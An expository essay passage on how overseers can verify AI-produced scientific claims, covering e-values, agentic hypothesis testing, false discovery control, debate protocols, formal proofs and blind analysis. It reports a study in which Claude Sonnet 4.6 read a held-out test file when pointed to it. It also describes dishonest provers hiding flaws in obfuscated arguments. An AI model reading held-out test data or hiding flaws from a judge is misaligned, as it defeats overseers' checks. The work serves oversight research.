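An overseer can check for this mismatch without understanding the network. On fresh data known to contain no effect, p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If too many are close to 0, the null data are wrong.

The hospital may not have such data. Doctors tend not to give the drug to diabetics, and shuffling the drug labels among patients would remove that pattern from the data. A network that has only learned to recognise diabetes could therefore beat every shuffled run. The tiny p-value would correctly rule out chance, but it would not show that the drug was responsible. The overseer could shuffle labels only among patients with similar medical histories, but that would account only for differences someone thought to record.

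### Evidence that allows repeated looks

An agent that invents hypotheses as it goes can also undermine the usual limit on false positives, which assumes that the analyst decided when to test the data before seeing any of it. Someone who recalculates an ordinary p-value after every new patient, and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05, will almost certainly get a false positive eventually if the patients never run out.

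An e-value is a measure of evidence that allows for repeated looks. It is a number, never negative, calculated from the data so that its average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true:

average of E under the null ≤ 1

Large e-values are evidence against the null. For example, a gambler with $1 bets that a coin is biased towards heads. Each head multiplies the gambler's money by 1.2 and each tail by 0.8. If the coin is fair, the average multiplier is 1, so the gambler's money at any point is an e-value for the hypothesis that the coin is fair. These multipliers are the likelihood ratios for a coin that lands heads 60% of the time against a fair coin.

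Rejecting the null only when E reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05, keeps the false-positive probability at or below α. This follows from Markov's inequality, because if E reached 20 more than 5% of the time under the null, those cases alone would push its average above 1.

The guarantee holds under repeated looks because no rule for quitting can make a fair game profitable. Suppose the gambler checks after every toss and quits on reaching $20. The average amount at the end is still at most $1, so at most 1 in 20 such gamblers can ever reach $20. Mathematicians call this result Ville's inequality. The analyst can therefore look after each observation and stop at any time. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, reaching $20 takes about 150 tosses on average.

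Reporting the best of many hypotheses is still unsafe with e-values, because the largest of several e-values is not itself an e-value. A weighted average of them is an e-value if the analyst chose the weights in advance. Those weights correct for the size of the search before it starts, so no correction is needed afterwards. With equal weights on a million hypotheses, one hypothesis alone would need an e-value of 20 million to bring the average to 20.

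Grosso and colleagues see little reason to abandon p-values for a fixed dataset that analysts can calibrate with null data. The most powerful e-values also require a specific alternative, like the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, and a search for anything unusual doesn't have one.

### How POPPER chains tests together

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces POPPER, a system of language-model agents that uses e-values to test hypotheses stated in ordinary words. One agent assumes the hypothesis is false and predicts something that should then be absent from the data. For example, if a gene has no role in a disease, its activity should be no different in the affected cells. Another model checks that the proposed test is relevant, and a second agent writes and runs code to obtain a p-value. POPPER converts each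 p-value to an e-value and multiplies it into a running product. It stops when the product reaches 1/α or it reaches its limit on the number of tests.

The conversion formula is e = κ × p^(κ−1), where κ is a number between 0 and 1 fixed in advance. With κ = 0.5, which matches the published figures, this is 0.5/√p. One run tested whether the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, an immune-signalling protein:

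| Test | p-value | Multiplier | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does ZAP70's protein bind to others in the interleukin-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Does its activity rise and fall with that of genes in the pathway? | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| Do variants that change its activity also affect the pathway? | No result | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Do people with rare mutations in it have unusual immune traits? | 0.00047 | 23 | 30.8 |

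The published total implies that the test with no result counted as p = 1, which halved the evidence. The total exceeded 10, the threshold at α = 0.1, so POPPER accepted the hypothesis.

The guarantee has three conditions. If the main hypothesis is false, the effect that each test looks for must be absent. Each p-value must be valid given everything the agents have already seen, so the agent designing the tests sees the column names and earlier results but not the data. The decision to stop must depend only on the evidence so far.

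Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on one general collection of hypotheses and two biological ones, creating false hypotheses by shuffling the columns of the data. With a target error rate of 10%, POPPER accepted 10.3%, 8.2% and 8.5% of the false hypotheses, and between 58% and 64% of the true ones. Without the relevance check, the error rates rose to 13%, 34% and 30%. Combining the p-values by Fisher's method, which assumes they are independent, gave error rates of 31%, 26% and 17%. Nine computational biologists were about as accurate as POPPER on one set of hypotheses but took almost ten times as long. With so few people, the comparison could have missed a substantial difference.

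These error rates may be lower than those on real data because they come from shuffled data, which contain no systematic artefacts. The hardest condition to guarantee is that the tests are relevant to the hypothesis. When Huang and colleagues analysed POPPER's failures, about 17% came from tests that were not logically linked to the hypothesis. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* highlights one of POPPER's false positives, in which a genetic variant was associated with a gene's activity in one type of white blood cell. An agent may take such an association as evidence that the variant regulates the gene when it does not.

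Multiplication also fails if tests reuse the same evidence. An e-value that is 20 with probability 1/20 and 0 otherwise has an average of 1, as required. If an agent runs the same test twice on the same patients and multiplies the results, it gets 400 with probability 1/20, and the average rises to 20. Averaging the two e-values instead would be valid however closely the tests were related, but it would add no evidence here.

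### Error budgets for a stream of hypotheses

POPPER limits the error rate for one hypothesis at a time. If it tested 1,000 false hypotheses at α = 0.1, it could accept about 100 of them. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would limit the false discovery rate, but it needs all the p-values before it makes any decision. *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values (2026)* points out that language-model agents often form new hypotheses after analysing data for earlier ones. Online methods can handle this because they decide on each result as it arrives.

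Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, built software around one such method, LORD, which starts with a fixed budget. Each test uses part of the budget, which sets the p-value needed for a discovery, and each discovery restores some of it. After a long run without discoveries, the thresholds become very strict. In Sargsyan's illustration, the second test had a p-value of 0.048 and failed because its threshold was 0.0025. The agent's code cannot skip these steps, because the surrounding software compares each p-value with its threshold and updates the budget.

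Sargsyan simulated 2,000 hypotheses, 10% of them true, and averaged the results over 100 runs. Testing each hypothesis at 0.05 without safeguards found 64% of the true effects, but 41% of the reported discoveries were false. LORD reduced the false share to 1.1%, well below the 5% target, but found only 29% of the true effects. In a typical run, LORD loses 70 of the 128 real discoveries and removes about 90 false ones.

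The simulation supplied valid p-values, but real agents may not. Sargsyan tested a common but faulty method of comparing two machine-learning models that treats overlapping test sets as independent, and found that it rejected 37% of true null hypotheses at a nominal 5% level. In a small case study, the method produced three "discoveries" that passed even LORD's thresholds, but none passed with a valid test on separate data. An agent can also choose the wrong test. *Fisher-R1 (2026)*, which introduces a benchmark of 425 hypothesis-testing tasks, describes a case in which GPT-5.4 identified outliers in a dataset but still used linear regression, which led it to report a false discovery.

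To keep the tests independent, Sargsyan's system gives each hypothesis its own portion of the held-out data, which greatly reduces statistical power. If the hospital held back 100,000 patients for 2,000 hypotheses, each hypothesis would be tested on only 50. The agent also must not be able to access the held-out data. When Sargsyan told Claude Sonnet 4.6 where the held-out file was and instructed it to use any test data it could find, every working program it wrote read the file. A sandbox without the file stopped all of them, but the main system did not yet use the sandbox.

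New data are much easier to collect when the object of study is an AI model. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to look for patterns in other models' behaviour, such as the dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. They checked each reported pattern with 100 new queries. The existing methods, which relied on the agent's judgment without any statistical test, had false discovery rates of 40% or more.

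Madras and colleagues then had each method use half its queries to propose patterns and the other half to test them. They converted the results to e-values and applied e-BH, a version of Benjamini–Hochberg that remains valid however the hypotheses are related. In its basic form, with a limit of 100 hypotheses and a target false discovery rate of 10%, a single discovery needs an e-value of at least 1,000, while ten discoveries need at least 100 each. The procedure brought false discovery rates down to around the target but lost 36% of the true discoveries on average.

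Part of that loss comes from fixing the limit in advance. If the agent tests only 20 hypotheses, a limit of 100 makes the thresholds five times stricter than necessary. Madras and colleagues' own method, DISCO, uses the number of hypotheses actually tested. To limit how much the results can influence that number, DISCO stops testing a hypothesis once its e-value is high enough or it has been tested for a fixed number of rounds. In the standard version, the agent choosing what to test next sees only rough bands of e-values and none of the model's outputs. DISCO found more true patterns than comparable methods with the same 10% target. But its guarantee assumes that each new answer is independent of the earlier ones, given the question. That is reasonable when the agent is querying an unchanging model, but not when a hospital keeps reanalysing data from the same patients.

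### How much a convincing result is worth

Often an overseer receives no valid p-value, only an output that looks right. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, apply the likelihood ratio to this case:

evidence = Pr(convincing | true) / Pr(convincing | false)

A generative model produces convincing outputs far more often than random choice would, even when the claim is false. A reader may therefore overestimate how strongly a detailed, realistic output supports the claim, reasoning that it could hardly have arisen by accident when so many other outputs were possible. Kamitani and Shirakawa call this overestimate phantom evidence.

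In their running example, the system effectively has only 50 options, so a false claim produces a convincing output on 1 attempt in 50. A reader who imagines a million possible outputs would put that chance at one in a million. A true claim produces a convincing output with probability 0.9. Without leakage, a convincing output from one attempt is therefore 0.9 / 0.02 = 45 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

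Now suppose that the researcher makes 20 independent attempts and reports the best. The probability that a false claim produces at least one convincing output is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 0.33. The ratio falls to 0.9 / 0.33, or about 2.7. With a prior of 1 in 100, a ratio of 45 would raise the claim's probability to 31%, but a ratio of 2.7 raises it to less than 3%. The reader who imagined a million options would be almost certain. (Twenty attempts would also give a true claim more chances to look convincing, but even if it always did, the ratio would be only 3.)

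A harder test can add information about whether a claim is true, but polishing the output can't. Kamitani and Shirakawa examine attempts to reconstruct what a person is seeing from brain activity. An image generator can make a picture look realistic even if the brain data contributed almost nothing. If realistic pictures appear 95% of the time when the method works and 90% when it doesn't, the likelihood ratio is only 1.06. If the test is instead to use the reconstruction to pick the true picture from 100 candidates, the success rates might be 90% and 1%, for a ratio of 90.

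The overseer can measure the denominator with null data, but this control must cover both the generator and the selection of its outputs. In the running example, checking the generator alone would give a false-alarm rate of 1 in 50, while repeating the whole 20-attempt procedure would give 1 in 3. Such controls can be hard to build because removing the effect may also remove whatever made the output convincing.

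Counting the 20 attempts separately would exaggerate the penalty if they were nearly identical, and counting 100 successful examples separately would exaggerate the evidence if they all came from the same model. Kamitani and Shirakawa calculate that n examples with a correlation of ρ between each pair are worth about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 examples are worth about nine independent ones, and adding more can't raise that above ten.

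They also concede that there is no single correct number of attempts, since nobody can list every analysis a researcher might have tried. They ask for a record of the analyses actually run and treat any count as a minimum. Even a perfect count would not correct for leakage, which can make almost every attempt look convincing whether or not the claim is true. The overseer then has to verify the claim independently.

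## Checking a claim without repeating the search

Checking an answer can take far less work than finding it. A person looking for the factors of 8,051 by hand might divide it by each prime in turn. The first 22 primes leave a remainder, but the 23rd, 83, goes in exactly 97 times. Checking that answer takes one multiplication, 83 × 97 = 8,051.

The two factors of a number are a certificate because the overseer can check them by multiplying. Whether the finder tried one pair, tried a trillion, or stole the answer, a wrong pair won't give the original number, so the overseer doesn't need to correct for how the finder searched.

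Claims that something doesn't exist are often harder to verify than claims that it does. Anyone can check that a given conference schedule has no clashes, but if an agent reports that every possible schedule has a clash, there may be no short proof of it.

### The elliptic-curve seeds

In October 2026, an Anthropic model solved a historical puzzle whose answer anyone can recompute. Much of the web's security relies on a few standard elliptic curves, which are equations of the form y² = x³ − 3x + b, calculated using only remainders after division by a large prime. The US standards agency NIST published them in 2000. For each curve, the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied a 160-bit number called a seed, and a scrambling function turned the seed into b. The NSA did not explain where the seeds came from. *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) describes the resulting suspicion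 that the agency had engineered values of b to weaken the encryption, just as it had put a backdoor in a different standard.

Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) quotes the best available story, from the NSA employee Jerry Solinas, who recalled scrambling a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". In 2023 the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for the answer. Faridi (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* that an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning the joke. The model took less than half an hour, according to Antipov's *Claude за полчаса раскрыл тайну чисел от АНБ* (2026). It found a pattern in the seeds' bits that pointed to an ordinary C random number generator, then worked out the generator's internal state and ran it backwards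 to its starting value, the time on the clock.

Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, gives the recipe:

1. Start the generator with the current time, counted in seconds since 1970.
2. Take 20 bytes of output, which is 160 bits, as a candidate seed.
3. Build the curve. If it fails the tests, take the next 20 bytes and try again.

For the widely used curve P-256, the starting time is 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the 1,842nd candidate matches the published seed exactly. Valsorda wrote a separate program to check the recipe, which he could do without knowing what else Claude had tried. The program produced ten published seeds from six starting times, including the seeds for all five NIST curves of this type.

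That hardly matters, as a rough calculation shows. If Claude was free to pick any of the roughly 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998 and any of the first 10,000 candidates, it had about 630 billion chances to match the P-256 seed by luck. There are 2^160 possible seeds, or about 1.5 × 10^48, so the Bonferroni bound on the probability of a lucky match is about 4 × 10^−37. If Claude had also tried a trillion other generators, each just as flexible, the bound would still be only 4 × 10^−25. Both bounds are for matching just one of the ten seeds. By contrast, a million tests were enough to make the hospital's p-value of 1 in 10 million unsurprising.

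The match is also strong evidence because NIST published the target 26 years earlier. A reviewer who reruns the hospital agent's code may also get an exact match, but only to a number the agent itself produced.

The recomputation shows how the seeds arose, but not that the NSA chose among them innocently. Valsorda's program accepts 21 candidates along the way, and nobody knows why 11 of them went unused. Valsorda supposed that the NSA could have picked any second in the two years and any of the first 16 acceptable candidates, which gives about a billion options, or 30 bits. The one detailed method anyone had described for exploiting the choice needed 70 bits, or about a trillion times as many options, so Valsorda rules that method out. Cook concludes that the curves had no backdoor. Antipov is more careful, saying that the finding makes a backdoor much less plausible but doesn't mathematically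 prove that nobody sought a hidden property.

### Formal proof

A formal proof is a certificate for a whole argument. The author writes the definitions, the theorem and every step in a language such as Lean. A small program called a kernel, which is the core of the proof checker, then tests each step against fixed rules.

Writing a proof this way usually requires far more detail than mathematicians publish. FrenzyMath's *Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) recounts that Grigori Perelman's proof of the original, three-dimensional conjecture filled fewer than 70 pages, and that a later book spelled it out in more than 500. Mathematicians and AI agents then formalized that exposition in Lean, completing most of the work in half a month.

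When a kernel can check the steps of a proof, nobody has to read them. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is 17.4 million lines of Lean long. According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), six checkers accepted it.

People still have to read the formal statement, because small conventions can change its meaning. In Lean, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 if the numbers are declared as natural numbers, which cannot be negative. A kernel will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Novaknown reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI, or 13%, did not state the theorem the accompanying paper claimed.

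How much people have to check varies by result. In December 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing an exotic sphere, a space that can be matched to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) counted nearly 328,000 lines of Lean in the release. The conjecture itself takes only a few lines, which the OpenAI team adapted from Lean's shared mathematical library. A reviewer needs to understand only those lines and the library definitions behind them. A badly named definition used only inside the proof cannot make the final theorem false.

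The Lean theorem covers only part of what OpenAI released. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the theorem establishes one exotic sphere, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The accompanying papers also argue that there are infinitely many, and mathematicians must assess that argument themselves. They must also assess one of the two proofs that exotic spheres exist. Morrison's *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026) notes that the proof using monopoles, a tool from physics, is in Lean, but the one using a theory Morrison helped develop is not.

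The invariant subspace problem asks whether every bounded linear operator, a well-behaved rule for transforming a space, must map some smaller closed part of the space into itself. Mathematicians had long had counterexamples in Banach spaces, which have a notion of length, but the problem was still open for Hilbert spaces, which also have angles. In December 2026, Anthropic released a counterexample in a Hilbert space. If the formal statement had mentioned only a Banach space, a valid proof could have established something already known. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) therefore traced every term in the statement back to its definition and confirmed that the space was a Hilbert space. Three separately written proof-checking kernels accepted the proof. People still have to work out why the counterexample works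 and what else the idea could solve.

Some theorems take much longer to state. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced, in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. The theorem lists all the finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of finite symmetries, as several infinite families and 26 exceptions. A reviewer needs to inspect the definition of every family and exception to know what the kernel has checked. If one definition were too broad, the theorem would be easier to prove, but mathematicians would learn less from it.

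A kernel also cannot check whether a result is new. Novaknown reports that the mathematician Terence Tao has tracked 32 AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős, and that 14 of them were already in earlier papers.

### Questioning a prover

When a claim has no certificate that the overseer can check, the overseer may still test it by asking questions. Suppose a friend says two colas taste different, but the overseer can't tell them apart. The overseer secretly tosses a coin to choose which cola to pour, then asks the friend which it is. If the colas are identical, the friend can only guess, and will be right half the time. The chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. This is an interactive proof, in which a prover with greater abilities convinces a weaker verifier by answering unpredictable questions.

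Random questions can also reduce the work needed to check a large calculation. Suppose an AI multiplies two tables of numbers, A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and reports the result as C. Repeating the calculation in the usual way takes a billion multiplications. Instead, the overseer can choose a random column r of 0s and 1s and compare A × (B × r) with C × r, which takes about 3 million. If one entry in C is wrong, the two results differ whenever r has a 1 in the matching place, which happens half the time. However many entries are wrong, each check has at least a 50% chance of exposing the error. Twenty checks, each with a new random column, take about 60 million multiplications and would miss a wrong table less than once in a million.

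Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, adapt interactive proofs to human verifiers who make mistakes. In their protocol, a person asks a language model for details of its argument and checks them one at a time. Each passed check adds evidence, and the person accepts the claim if the total evidence reaches a threshold within a fixed number of rounds. If any check fails, the person rejects the claim. The protocol limits the chance of accepting a false claim whatever strategy the model uses, provided that someone can state in advance how often a check might pass a false claim and how often the person might carry it out wrongly.

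Adding checks catches more false claims but also rejects more true ones. Suppose each check exposes a false claim half the time, and the reviewer's only mistake is to fail a good answer 2% of the time. With five checks, about 3% of false claims and 90% of true claims pass. With 20 checks, almost no false claims pass, but only about 67% of true ones do.

The known chance of exposing an error is the hardest condition to meet. Zhang and colleagues had one language model question another about its answers to two sets of difficult problems with known solutions, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. Answers the questioner accepted without revision were more accurate than the others for some pairs of models but not all. A model's questions may seem probing but have no guaranteed chance of finding a mistake.

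Random checks also work poorly when an error can be confined to a single step. If the hospital agent's trace log has 10,000 steps and one contains a fatal mistake, a reviewer who checks 100 random steps has only a 1% chance of seeing it, so the reviewer needs someone to point it out.

### Debate

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, a second AI has that job. One version breaks the argument into smaller and smaller parts:

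1. The proponent gives an answer and supports it with several sub-claims.
2. The opponent picks a sub-claim that it says is false.
3. The proponent supports that sub-claim with smaller ones, and the opponent picks again.
4. When a sub-claim is simple enough, the judge checks it and decides the whole debate on it.

If every claim rests on ten smaller ones, an argument with a million basic steps is only six levels deep. The judge sees about 60 sub-claims and has to check only the last one. This works if the opponent can find the flaw, because it can then lead the judge to that flaw.

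A dishonest proponent can try to avoid being caught by building an argument whose flaw no one, including the proponent, can locate. Researchers call this the obfuscated-argument problem. The opponent may know that the conclusion is false, perhaps because it has solved the problem another way, but every sub-claim looks plausible. If the false claim at each level is split into ten sub-claims, only one of which is false, and the opponent has to guess which one, its chance of reaching the flaw after six levels is one in a million. If it guesses wrong, it ends up attacking a true statement and loses.

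Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 to address this problem. The prover again splits the claim into sub-claims, but the estimator gives each one a probability instead of having to say which is false. The prover must then choose one probability and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. A prover that doesn't know where its own argument fails will also struggle to spot a wrong estimate, so hiding the flaw no longer gives it the same advantage.

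The guarantee applies only to stable arguments, in which small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. Many long arguments aren't stable. Suppose a conclusion depends on 100 independent steps, all of which must be right. If each step has a 99.9% chance of being right, the conclusion has a probability of about 90%. At 99% per step, that falls to about 37%. An honest prover would need to find a stable argument for the same conclusion, and there may not be one.

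### Debate experiments

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, recount that in earlier experiments debate helped when the debaters could quote from a passage that the judge could not see. When the judge could already see everything, the benefit was smaller or absent. Some of the gain therefore came from giving the judge missing information rather than from helping the judge reason.

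In their own study, from May 2026, the judge was a weaker model that could see both the problem and the proposed answer. A strong model proposed the answer and argued for it, and a critic, another copy of the strong model, said whether it agreed and why. The judge then decided whether the answer was correct. For comparison, the researchers used consultancy, in which the judge hears only from the proposer.

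All the tasks had known answers. They were 976 programming problems, scored by running test cases, and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, each with one correct grid. The researchers measured macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, so a judge can't score well by approving everything.

| Task | Debater and judge | Problems each solved alone | Change in macro-F1 with debate, in points |
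|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 74%, 65% | +14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65%, 52% | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 68%, 59% | +1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 63%, 13% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 61%, 29% | +15.7 |

The two small changes were not statistically significant. The gain for the largest Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the three pairs that benefited, debate reduced the share of wrong answers that judges approved by 7 to 10 percentage points, without making them reject many more correct answers.

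Debate didn't help in the second Qwen pair, even though the gap in problem-solving ability was wider than in the first, so a more capable debater was not enough. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge actually checked the critic's objections. In the other two pairs, judges tended to summarise the objections as if they were testimony. This pattern is plausible but not established, since it rests on only five pairs. An overseer can still test both conditions on problems with known answers before relying on a critic.

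Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique provided most of the benefit. This suggests that the benefit didn't depend on the step-by-step narrowing that makes debate attractive in theory. In the programming tasks, a critic could instead give an input on which the program fails. That input is a certificate of an error, even though there is no such short certificate that the program is correct on every input.

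Engels and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), studied how the success of oversight changes as the gap in ability between the overseer and the model it oversees grows. They had models of different strengths play four oversight games: debate, the deception game Mafia, a search for backdoors in code, and a wargame. They measured ability with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, and fitted curves relating a model's general ability to its success in each game. They then used the curves to estimate how well a chain of oversight would work, in which a trusted model vets a slightly stronger one, which then vets the next. For a total gap of 400 Elo points, at which the stronger chess player would be expected to score about 91%, the estimated success rates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for backdoors and 9.4% for the wargame. The rates fell further for larger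 gaps. These estimates come from the fitted curves, not from running such a chain on real research.

Experiments on oversight may also overstate judges' ability. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, point out that most of these experiments score only the verdict, so a judge gets full marks for rejecting a wrong answer for a bad reason. They assembled problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and other subjects, with expert notes on the errors in each flawed solution. One set of tests contains arguments that give the correct verdict on whether a program is right but misidentify the error. A judge who relies on such arguments may do well on test problems and fail on harder ones.

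### When the evidence is missing

Even a perfect debate between models can't make up for missing data. Suppose two models debate whether the blood-pressure drug protects patients' eyes or only seems to because doctors avoided giving it to diabetics. If the hospital recorded who had diabetes, the reviewer can check the records the models point to. Otherwise, both explanations may predict the existing records equally well. In that case the likelihood ratio is 1, and further argument about those records can't change it. Someone has to measure the patients' blood sugar or test the drug on new patients.

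For this reason, an empirical anomaly rarely has a complete certificate. The reviewer can recompute the p-value, and a formal proof can establish that the statistical formula is correct under its assumptions. Neither shows that the doctors diagnosed the eye disease correctly or that the hospital recorded everything that mattered. The elliptic-curve seeds were an exception because the data were exact and the explanation reproduced every bit. A critic of the eye-disease claim might help most by naming the missing measurement.

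## Blind analysis

When nobody can collect the data again, the overseer depends on how carefully the original analysts looked for their own mistakes. People tend to stop looking once the answer seems right. *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* describes how physicists commonly compare their result with accepted theory or earlier experiments and look for a bug if it disagrees. They will probably find one, and they keep looking until the agreement is acceptable.

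Suppose the accepted value of some quantity is 100 but the true value is 110. A team's analysis has two bugs, one that adds 10 and one that subtracts 10, so its first result is 110. This looks wrong, so the team searches for a mistake, finds the bug that adds 10 and fixes it. The result is now 100, so the team stops looking and publishes with the second bug still in the analysis. Although the team fixed a real mistake and did nothing dishonest, its result went from correct to 10 too low.

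Klein and Roodman (2005), in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, call this experimenter's bias, the unintended pull of a result towards what people expect or want. It can also create discoveries. Physicists choose which collisions to count using rules called cuts, and many settings of a cut are equally defensible. In one of Klein and Roodman's examples, a search starts with 2,500 events and applies ten cuts that should each keep 90% of them. If the physicists set the cuts while watching the signal, and each cut keeps just 1% more events than it should, an effect of about 3σ appears from nothing. (Klein and Roodman concede that gaining 1% on every cut would take hard work or a lucky fluctuation to start from.)

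Blind analysis hides the answer until the team has fixed its method. Peiris (2014), in *Considerations in the Interpretation of Cosmological Anomalies*, bases it on the idea that the value of a measurement contains no information about its correctness. An expected value is indeed poor evidence that an analysis has no mistakes, but the idea is a little too strong, since an absurd value is good evidence of a mistake.

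### Dunnington's hidden angle

In 1932 the physicist Frank Dunnington reported a measurement of the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. The ratio was proportional to the angle between the electron source and the detector. Roodman (2003), in *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics*, recounts that Dunnington asked his machinist to pick an arbitrary angle near 340°. An error of one degree would change the answer by about 0.3%, so Dunnington could make every correction without knowing the final result. He measured the angle accurately only when he was ready to publish.

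In a modern equivalent, NIST physicist Stephan Schlamminger spent ten years measuring the gravitational constant by repeating a French experiment. According to SciTechDaily, his colleague Patrick Abbott subtracted a secret number, known only to him, from some of the measured masses. Schlamminger nearly opened the envelope containing the number in 2022, but stopped after realising that he had missed something important. Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues (2026) report in *Redetermination of the Gravitational Constant with the BIPM torsion balance at NIST* that the result, once he had opened the envelope, was lower than the French one. Without the secret number, the team would have been tempted to keep making corrections until the two experiments agreed.

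### Forms of blinding

If physicists know where a signal would appear, they can hide that region. Around 1990, the E791 experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory looked for a type of kaon decay that was not expected under accepted theory. Any such decay would fall inside a small box on a plot of two measured quantities. The team tuned its selection criteria on events outside the box, then looked inside and found nothing.

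If the result is a single number, the analysis program can add a secret offset. KTeV, an experiment on a subtle difference between matter and antimatter, used this formula:

displayed value = (+1 or −1) × true value + C

A random number generator set both the sign and the constant C, which was typically dozens of times larger than the precision the team wanted. The random sign hid whether a correction had moved the result up or down.

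The Muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab, which measured the magnetism of a heavier relative of the electron, put its offset in the hardware. The detectors' clock ran at a secret frequency slightly below its nominal one, and *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb* (2025) notes that Fermilab physicists outside the collaboration set that frequency. Each analysis group also added its own software offset, so the groups could not compare answers. The *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (2026) reports that the groups switched to a common offset only after each had finished and independent reviewers had checked the details. Comparing the results then exposed small problems in two of the seven analyses, which the groups fixed before anyone revealed the clock's frequency.

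A third method alters the data. Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen (2025), in *Analysis Blinding as a Potential Means to Foster a Productive Collaboration*, recommend that a data manager shuffle the outcomes among participants. Shuffling removes the effect but still lets the analyst look for outliers and inattentive participants. In counting experiments, physicists can add or remove events instead. The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory, which counted neutrons released by neutrinos from the Sun, mixed in an unknown number of neutrons produced by cosmic rays and removed an unknown fraction of all events, between 20% and 40%.

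| Form | Who holds the secret | What analysts can tune while blind | When they see the answer | What they can change afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden region | Usually the team, which agrees not to look | Cuts and the estimate of ordinary events, using data outside the region | Once both are fixed | They can add a forgotten cut if they say so and assess its effect, but not adjust cuts to keep or drop particular events |
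| Secret offset | A computer program or an outsider | Almost everything except the comparison with earlier results | After internal review | They can correct real mistakes if they disclose them |
| Shuffled or mixed data | A data manager, or software that conceals the changes | The whole analysis | After they fix or register the analysis | They should report any change as a deviation |

Klein and Roodman see no reason to publish a result known to be wrong just because the analysis was blind. Researchers on a gravity experiment at the University of California, Irvine, found a good compromise by publishing their blind result first and their later improvements separately, so readers could see what had changed.

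Blinding is hardest when nobody knows what the search will find. Klein and Roodman point out that physicists can't hide the part of the data where a new particle would appear if they don't know its mass. Of the methods they review, only splitting the data is readily usable in that case. The hospital's agent has the same problem with its million hypotheses, although shuffling the records could still hide every answer at once.

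### Evidence of bias

Measurements of the speed of light are the classic suspected case of bias toward an expected result. Four measurements from the 1930s were all about 17 km/s too low. A later review suggested that each investigator had searched for errors until the result was close to the accepted value, then stopped.

Klein and Roodman looked for the same pattern in four other quantities, including the lifetime of the neutron. They compared each measurement with the published average at the time and with the modern value, using χ², which divides each deviation by its stated uncertainty, squares the result and adds up the squares. If the uncertainties are right, χ² should be close to the number of independent measurements, here about 83. It was 131 for the earlier averages and 250 for the modern values, so the measurements were closer to the averages accepted at the time than to the modern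 values.

In the university lecture *Physics 403*, BenZvi calls this a bandwagon effect. Klein and Roodman are more cautious. They chose the four quantities by hand, and they note that experiments using the same technique may share an unknown artefact and so agree on a wrong value. Blinding would not have prevented that. The earlier averages also fit poorly, since a χ² of 131 would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand.

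Another clue from Roodman is that measurements of the relative lifetimes of B mesons, a family of short-lived particles, agreed so closely that chance would produce such agreement only 1.5% of the time. But the same pattern would appear if physicists overstated their uncertainties, and this example attracted attention because it was unusual.

A more direct case is the "split A2", a particle that seemed in the 1960s to have two peaks where theorists expected one. According to UBC's lecture slides *Blind Analyses*, the experimenters threw out whole runs in which the split did not appear. The detector was so complex that they could always find some reason to reject a run.

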